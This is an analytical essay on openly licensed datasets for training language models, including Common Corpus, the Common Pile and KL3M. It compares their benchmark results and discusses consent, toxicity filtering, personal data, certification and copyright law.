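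This is better evidence that Comma is the stronger dataset for English, because the team had no stake in either one. But the lead is modest. The two datasets tied on two of the tests, and Nezhurina and colleagues report that which one is weaker depends on the size of the model. They did not repeat the runs with different random starting points, so they can't tell how much of a 0.03 gap is due to chance. They also tuned their training method on two web datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. That may have favoured web text.

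The gap between the open datasets and the best web data is much larger. FineWeb-Edu scored 0.57, and Nemotron-CC-HQ, Nvidia's selection from Common Crawl, scored 0.64.

One dataset with a looser claim to openness came close to FineWeb-Edu, scoring 0.56. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes this collection of 211 billion tokens, which combines openly licensed text with "risk-mitigated" material. Several people worked on both papers, so this result is less independent than the comparison between Comma and Common Corpus.

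Unlike the other open datasets, MixtureVitae contains a lot of instructions, worked mathematics and reasoning, much of it written by language models. Most of its advantage comes from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tests on which such material helps. Without those two tests, its lead over Comma falls from 0.06 to 0.03 on the remaining nine. Nguyen and colleagues report that it overtakes FineWeb-Edu on an average of ten tests, but in later scores from Nezhurina and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu leads on the same ten, by 0.60 to 0.57.

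MixtureVitae would not pass the Common Pile's rules because it includes synthetic text and because Nguyen and colleagues rely on a fair use argument for some government websites. They used only synthetic text from permissively licensed models, but a model can have such a licence whatever it was trained on. Their results suggest that models trained on open datasets perform worse partly because those datasets lack instructions and exercises, which people could write and license openly.

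### The Comma models

EleutherAI also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Comma dataset: Comma v0.1-1T, trained on 1 trillion tokens, and Comma v0.1-2T, trained on 2 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues used 11 tests to compare them with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The 1T model averaged 54.7, against 53.4 for Llama 1, and the 2T model averaged 57.4, against 55.8 for Llama 2.

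The Comma models' leads over Llama 1 and Llama 2 both come from the two coding tests. On these, Comma v0.1-1T scored 36.5 and 35.5, against 19.9 and 27.9 for Llama 1. Without them, Llama 1 is ahead by about one point and Llama 2 by about one and a half. The Comma models do better on MMLU and much worse on HellaSwag, as in the small test. Overall, they match models trained on unlicensed text.

The longer run went through the same mixture about twice, so the model saw some sources up to 16 times. Its scores improved on most tests but fell from 52.8 to 45.8 on the harder ARC questions. Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would do better.

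These comparisons are dated, because Llama 1 and Llama 2 were released in 2023. Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, released in April 2025, to show how much models had improved since then. It averaged 71.3, but it had trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Comma results show that open text could produce a model as good as those from 2023 on the same training budget. Nobody has tested whether open text could also match Qwen3 8B with 36 trillion tokens, because no open dataset is nearly that large.

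### The Pleias models

Pleias trained two much smaller models on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. It trained the 350M model on the filtered trillion tokens. It trained the 1.2B model on the whole corpus and then three times on the filtered part, for about 5 trillion tokens in all.

Langlais and colleagues tested the models in many languages. MultiBLiMP tests whether a model can pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, XStoryCloze whether it can pick the right ending for a short story, and XCOPA whether it can pick the more likely cause or effect of an event. Every question has two options, so guessing scores about 0.5.

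| Model | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 350M | 0.774 | 0.509 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.762 | 0.533 | 0.544 |
| XGLM 564M | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| BLOOM 560M | 0.683 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Pleias 1.2B | 0.797 | 0.526 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.799 | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 0.710 | 0.569 | 0.574 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.699 | 0.517 | 0.518 |

Langlais and colleagues conclude that their models "perform comparably" to others of their size. The grammar results support this, since the 350M model beat the three other small models and the 1.2B model almost matched Google's Gemma 3. The conclusion is too favorable for the other two tests. The 350M model came last of four on both and scored barely above chance on XStoryCloze, while the 1.2B model beat only OLMo, whose training data is mostly English.

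Training on old books seems to have made the models unusually good at Latin and Middle French. The 350M model scored 0.874 on Latin grammar, compared with 0.651 for the small Gemma, and 0.997 on Middle French, compared with 0.741. These abilities are more useful to a library or a historian than to a company building a chatbot.

No test compares the Comma and Pleias models directly, and they differ too much in size for their scores to show which dataset is better. No one has run the controlled comparison in French or German, where Common Corpus should have its greatest advantage because the Comma dataset has almost no text in either language.

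Langlais and colleagues write that Common Corpus is currently "only large enough to train small models", but EleutherAI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on far less distinct text by repeating it. The statement reflects how long developers now train models rather than a hard limit. Langlais and colleagues note that the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 3,000 times more text than recommended in the Chinchilla study, a well-known analysis of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. That recommendation is about 20 tokens per parameter, so Common Corpus's two trillion tokens would be enough for a 100-billion-parameter model, though it would probably still perform worse than a model of the same size trained on 36 trillion.

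## Does an open licence make training data ethical?

The full title of the Common Corpus paper calls the dataset "the largest collection of ethical data". Langlais and colleagues refer to "legal and ethical criteria", which seem to be six recommendations they say they follow: document the sources, record the licences, cover many languages, share the tools, check text quality and remove sensitive personal data. In this sense, "ethical" covers both a developer's right to use a text and what the text contains.

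Kandpal and colleagues more modestly call their work on the Common Pile "a substantial first step". They worry mainly that creators rarely agree to AI training on their work or get paid for it. They cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Creators whose work is in the Common Pile aren't paid for its use either, so the dataset resolves at most the complaint about permission.

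For Bommarito and colleagues, ethics is mostly about consent and property. They mainly object that developers took text from people whose jobs the models may replace. They also accuse the field of AI ethics of caring more about openness and alignment than about creators' rights. But property rules protect only owners, so they don't protect the people named in lawsuits, who don't own the court records. KL3M includes more than 16 million documents from RECAP, an archive of US court records.

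### What the rivals agreed on

In June 2024 Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together 30 researchers and practitioners to work out how to build open datasets. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, wrote up the results. Langlais, Jillian Bommarito and Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, are all among the authors, so the paper is the nearest thing to a common position. It has seven principles:

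1. Help smaller developers compete with the big companies.
2. Make datasets reproducible, so that outsiders can check them.
3. Reduce harm, and let people state whether they want their work used.
4. Include more languages and cultures.
5. Give something back to the people and institutions who supply the data.
6. Work with groups that share these aims, such as Wikipedia and libraries.
7. Preserve the data for the long term.

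The authors also agree that something can be legal without being ethical, and that nobody should put restrictive terms on public domain works.

These principles are broad, and the teams apply them differently. Baack and colleagues want dataset builders to have a plan for removing text when someone objects. EleutherAI wanted the Common Pile to stay fixed for years so that researchers could compare models trained on identical text. At the time, it had no plans to change the dataset after release. Pleias wants a community to keep revising Common Corpus, which makes removal easier and exact comparison harder. Baack and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. Removing text from a dataset also does little about copies people have already downloaded.

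The paper doesn't settle the argument over share-alike licences either. Its entry on KL3M describes Wikipedia as a legal risk, while its appendix on the Common Pile lists Wikipedia as one of that dataset's sources.

Langlais and colleagues say they follow Baack and colleagues' advice to respect and record people's preferences, and cite the source addresses and licences in their metadata as evidence. This covers only part of the advice, because Baack and colleagues also mention robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers may collect.

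The Common Pile team gave something back to the YouTube channels whose videos it had used by sending them its transcripts. Pleias hopes its OCR corrections will be useful to libraries and archives. Some of these institutions are wary of Common Corpus because they paid to digitise the material and have no control over what Pleias does with it. They have no copyright to enforce, so an open licence can't resolve their complaint. Baack and colleagues leave open whether technology companies should help pay for the scanning.

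### A certificate for KL3M

In March 2024, Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* named KL3M, from the company 273 Ventures, as the nonprofit's first certified large language model. Ed Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained to certify companies that get permission for the copyrighted work they train on, and nine companies had certified models when Scientific American profiled him in *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. The certification came a year before the ALEA Institute released the open KL3M dataset, so it doesn't cover everything now in KL3M.

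Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be covered by a contract with the rights holder, carry a suitable open licence, be in the public domain worldwide or belong to the developer. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records. Fairly Trained reviews a written submission and reassesses each model every year, for an annual fee of $500 to $6,000 depending on revenue. The published process doesn't mention inspecting the data, so a certificate is probably only as reliable as the developer's own account.

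The other two teams' models probably wouldn't pass Fairly Trained's certification. Books in the Common Pile were selected by their US copyright status alone, which breaks the worldwide rule. Fairly Trained also applies its requirements to any other models a developer uses, including those that generate synthetic data. That would count against Pleias for using OCRonos, its Llama-based repair tool, and probably against EleutherAI for using Whisper. KL3M might have trouble too, because it includes company filings with no named licence.

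Fairly Trained requires consent but not payment or credit. The organisation argues in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* that owners who are asked for permission can demand payment and credit in return. That works when the parties negotiate a contract, but an open licence gives everyone permission in advance, so nobody comes back to negotiate with the owner.

### Did the owners agree to this?

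Someone who put a CC BY licence on a blog in 2012 was probably thinking of people quoting or translating it, and is unlikely to have had language models in mind. Kandpal and colleagues concede that an open licence doesn't necessarily mean the owner had "specifically contemplated" training, but argue that most open licences cover future technology. The Common Pile team's announcement quotes CC BY 4.0, which allows use "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter created".

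This reply is fairly good as a legal argument, though the quoted words are about media and formats, and training is better described as a new purpose. The permission to use a work for any purpose supports the argument better. The reply is weaker as a moral argument, because a person can grant a broad licence and still be dismayed by what others do with the work. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so an owner who regrets granting permission can't withdraw it.

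Some writers had little choice about using an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues note that scientific papers often carry open licences because of open access mandates, and anyone who writes for Wikipedia or Stack Exchange has to accept the site's licence. These writers did consent, but consent was a condition of publishing there.

The objection doesn't apply to public domain text, which is more than half of Common Corpus. It is weaker for anything people licensed after ChatGPT made AI training widely known in late 2022, which probably includes some of the Common Pile's more recent text.

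A site's robots.txt file gives some evidence of what its owner wants now. In her talk for the Open Source Initiative, Biderman said that these files sometimes conflict with the site's licence. Someone who licenses a site openly but blocks AI crawlers may well oppose training, or may just want to limit the cost of the traffic. A count of such sites would give a rough idea of how many owners object.

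### Old books and modern standards

Nobody needs permission to reprint a racist newspaper from 1880, but a developer may not want a model to learn from it. Pleias began working on this problem early. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes Celadon, a classifier built for the old books and newspapers in Common Corpus. Existing toxicity filters, made for web pages, did badly on this material. One was sensitive to capital letters and to words such as "army" and "fear". Lists of banned words were also unreliable, since in one newspaper collection "bitch" always meant a female animal.

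The team scored passages from 0 to 3 in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. People labelled only 15 passages, which the team used to choose and instruct a larger model, Llama 3.1. Llama then labelled two million more. The team trained Celadon, a small model, on about 640,000 of those, although the later Common Corpus paper gives the figure as two million. Celadon runs about 40 times faster than Llama, which matters for a corpus of this size.

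In each category except violence, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. Ordinary accuracy is therefore misleading, because a classifier that called every passage harmless would score very well. Celadon scored between 70% and 75% on a measure that corrects for this. That score measures only its agreement with Llama's labels, and the 15 passages are too few to show how often Llama agrees with people.

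A more basic flaw is that the rules for acting on the scores use only a passage's total. A passage with a total of 4 to 6 gets a content warning, and Llama rewrites passages that total 7 or more. No category can contribute more than 3, so a passage must score in at least three categories to reach 7. An article that promotes racial hatred and calls for violence would score at most 6 on those two counts and get only a warning. Arnett and colleagues deliberately set the thresholds high to preserve the historical record, and other developers can change them. A limit for each category would fit their aim better than a limit on the total.

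Rewriting can also misrepresent the original text. When a passage contained nothing but hatred, Llama turned it into a statement against hatred. The result may be good material for a chatbot, but a historian who wants a model of nineteenth-century opinion would be training it on views the writer never held.

Biderman said in her talk that there was almost no research on the social biases that models might learn from old public domain books. Celadon measures what is in the text, which isn't enough to infer how a model trained on it will behave.

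### Invented phone numbers

Langlais and colleagues also remove personal data. They use Presidio, a Microsoft tool, to find phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers, IP addresses and web addresses. With its standard settings, Presidio caught only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers. The team raised this to 85% by adding its own patterns, which still miss about one in seven of these texts.

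They replace what they find with invented but realistic values. They reason that a blank or a tag would change the form of the text and might leave a model worse at handling real addresses and numbers. This is sensible for training, but an invented phone number may belong to someone. It also makes the text less reliable as a record, since a reader can't easily tell a real number from an invented one.

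The list does not include names. That is understandable, since removing names from the texts would ruin most history and journalism, but living people who are named still have privacy rights under European law.

### Other ways to the same end

Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative released Institutional Books in June 2025, about a week after the Common Pile. It contains almost a million public domain books from Harvard's library, about 242 billion tokens. Users must give their contact details and may not redistribute the data or use it commercially, so a company such as Pleias could not build a product on it.

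In Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025), Alek Tarkowski defends these terms. He argues that without them the largest AI companies would simply take the books, while Harvard can now negotiate with them and ask for something in return. Biderman does not consider the dataset open, because its terms restrict books that belong to everyone. The best-practice paper's rule against restricting public domain works supports her view, but its authors are undecided about whether open datasets may need limits on access to prevent exploitation.

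Tarkowski has the better argument about money, since scanning and hosting are expensive and open release brings in no revenue. But the terms exclude small companies as well as large ones, and a small company has less to offer in a negotiation.

A Swiss team instead used ordinary web pages, leaving out sites whose owners had objected. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team collected the robots.txt files of the largest sites in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its pages from the whole dataset, including pages that others had crawled as far back as 2013. This removed only about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

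*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) also found that respecting these opt-outs does little harm to a model's performance. However, its experiments used fairly small models, and the loss could grow as more sites opt out.

The Swiss method gave the team over seven times as much text as Common Corpus contains, but the team took silence as consent, using pages from sites that had disappeared or had no robots.txt file. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they limit themselves to "permissively-licensed data", which is true of their code but not of most web pages. They also use a training method that leaves some tokens out of the learning signal so that the model can't easily memorise whole passages, a precaution that is less necessary with the open datasets.

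They also used Pleias' labelled examples to train a toxicity filter for modern web pages. Arnett and colleagues had warned that filters made for the web fail on old newspapers, and filters made for old newspapers could easily fail on the web too.

Paid licensing gives owners the clearest choice and some income, but it also favours rich companies. EleutherAI complained in the best-practice paper that large developers can afford exclusive deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which small developers and public institutions can't match. Langlais objects that such deals encourage owners to close off text that used to be free.

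Other teams have continued to build openly licensed datasets. *The German Commons*, released by Lukas Gienapp and colleagues in October 2025, has 154 billion tokens of German, compared with roughly 120 billion in Common Corpus. Bram Vanroy's C5, also from 2025, collects Creative Commons pages in several languages from Common Crawl. Langlais and colleagues say that C5 and similar projects have struggled to tell whether a licence covers a whole page or just one photograph on it.

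### Courts and regulators

When Bommarito and colleagues published their paper in April 2025, American court rulings seemed to support their caution. A court had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a legal research tool, and judges had let lawsuits against Meta and Microsoft proceed despite motions to dismiss them.

Two rulings that June favoured developers more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their sales, but suggested that authors with better evidence could often win. Both were trial judges, so other courts are free to disagree.

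These rulings give a company that buys its books and keeps them private less legal reason to use open data. They strengthen the case for knowing where every file came from, since it was the pirated copies that proved expensive. They help EleutherAI and Pleias much less, because both publish the texts as well as training on them.

European law doesn't require open licences either. It lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act as adopted allows fines from August 2026. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their filters to meet these rules. Their approach is plausible, but an owner can also opt out in a site's terms of use, which a check of robots.txt would miss.

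Langlais and colleagues claim that their release shows open research is possible "in compliance with even the strictest AI regulations", such as the EU's AI Act. Common Corpus does make compliance easier. Most of its text needs no opt-out check, and a developer could write much of the required summary from the published list of sources. But the Act puts these duties on whoever develops the model, so a dataset can't fulfil them. The claim is also too strong because copyright and privacy law apply as well. A developer in Paris would still have to find out whether the corpus really contains newspapers from as late as 1990, and decide what to do about the missed phone numbers and the names of living people.
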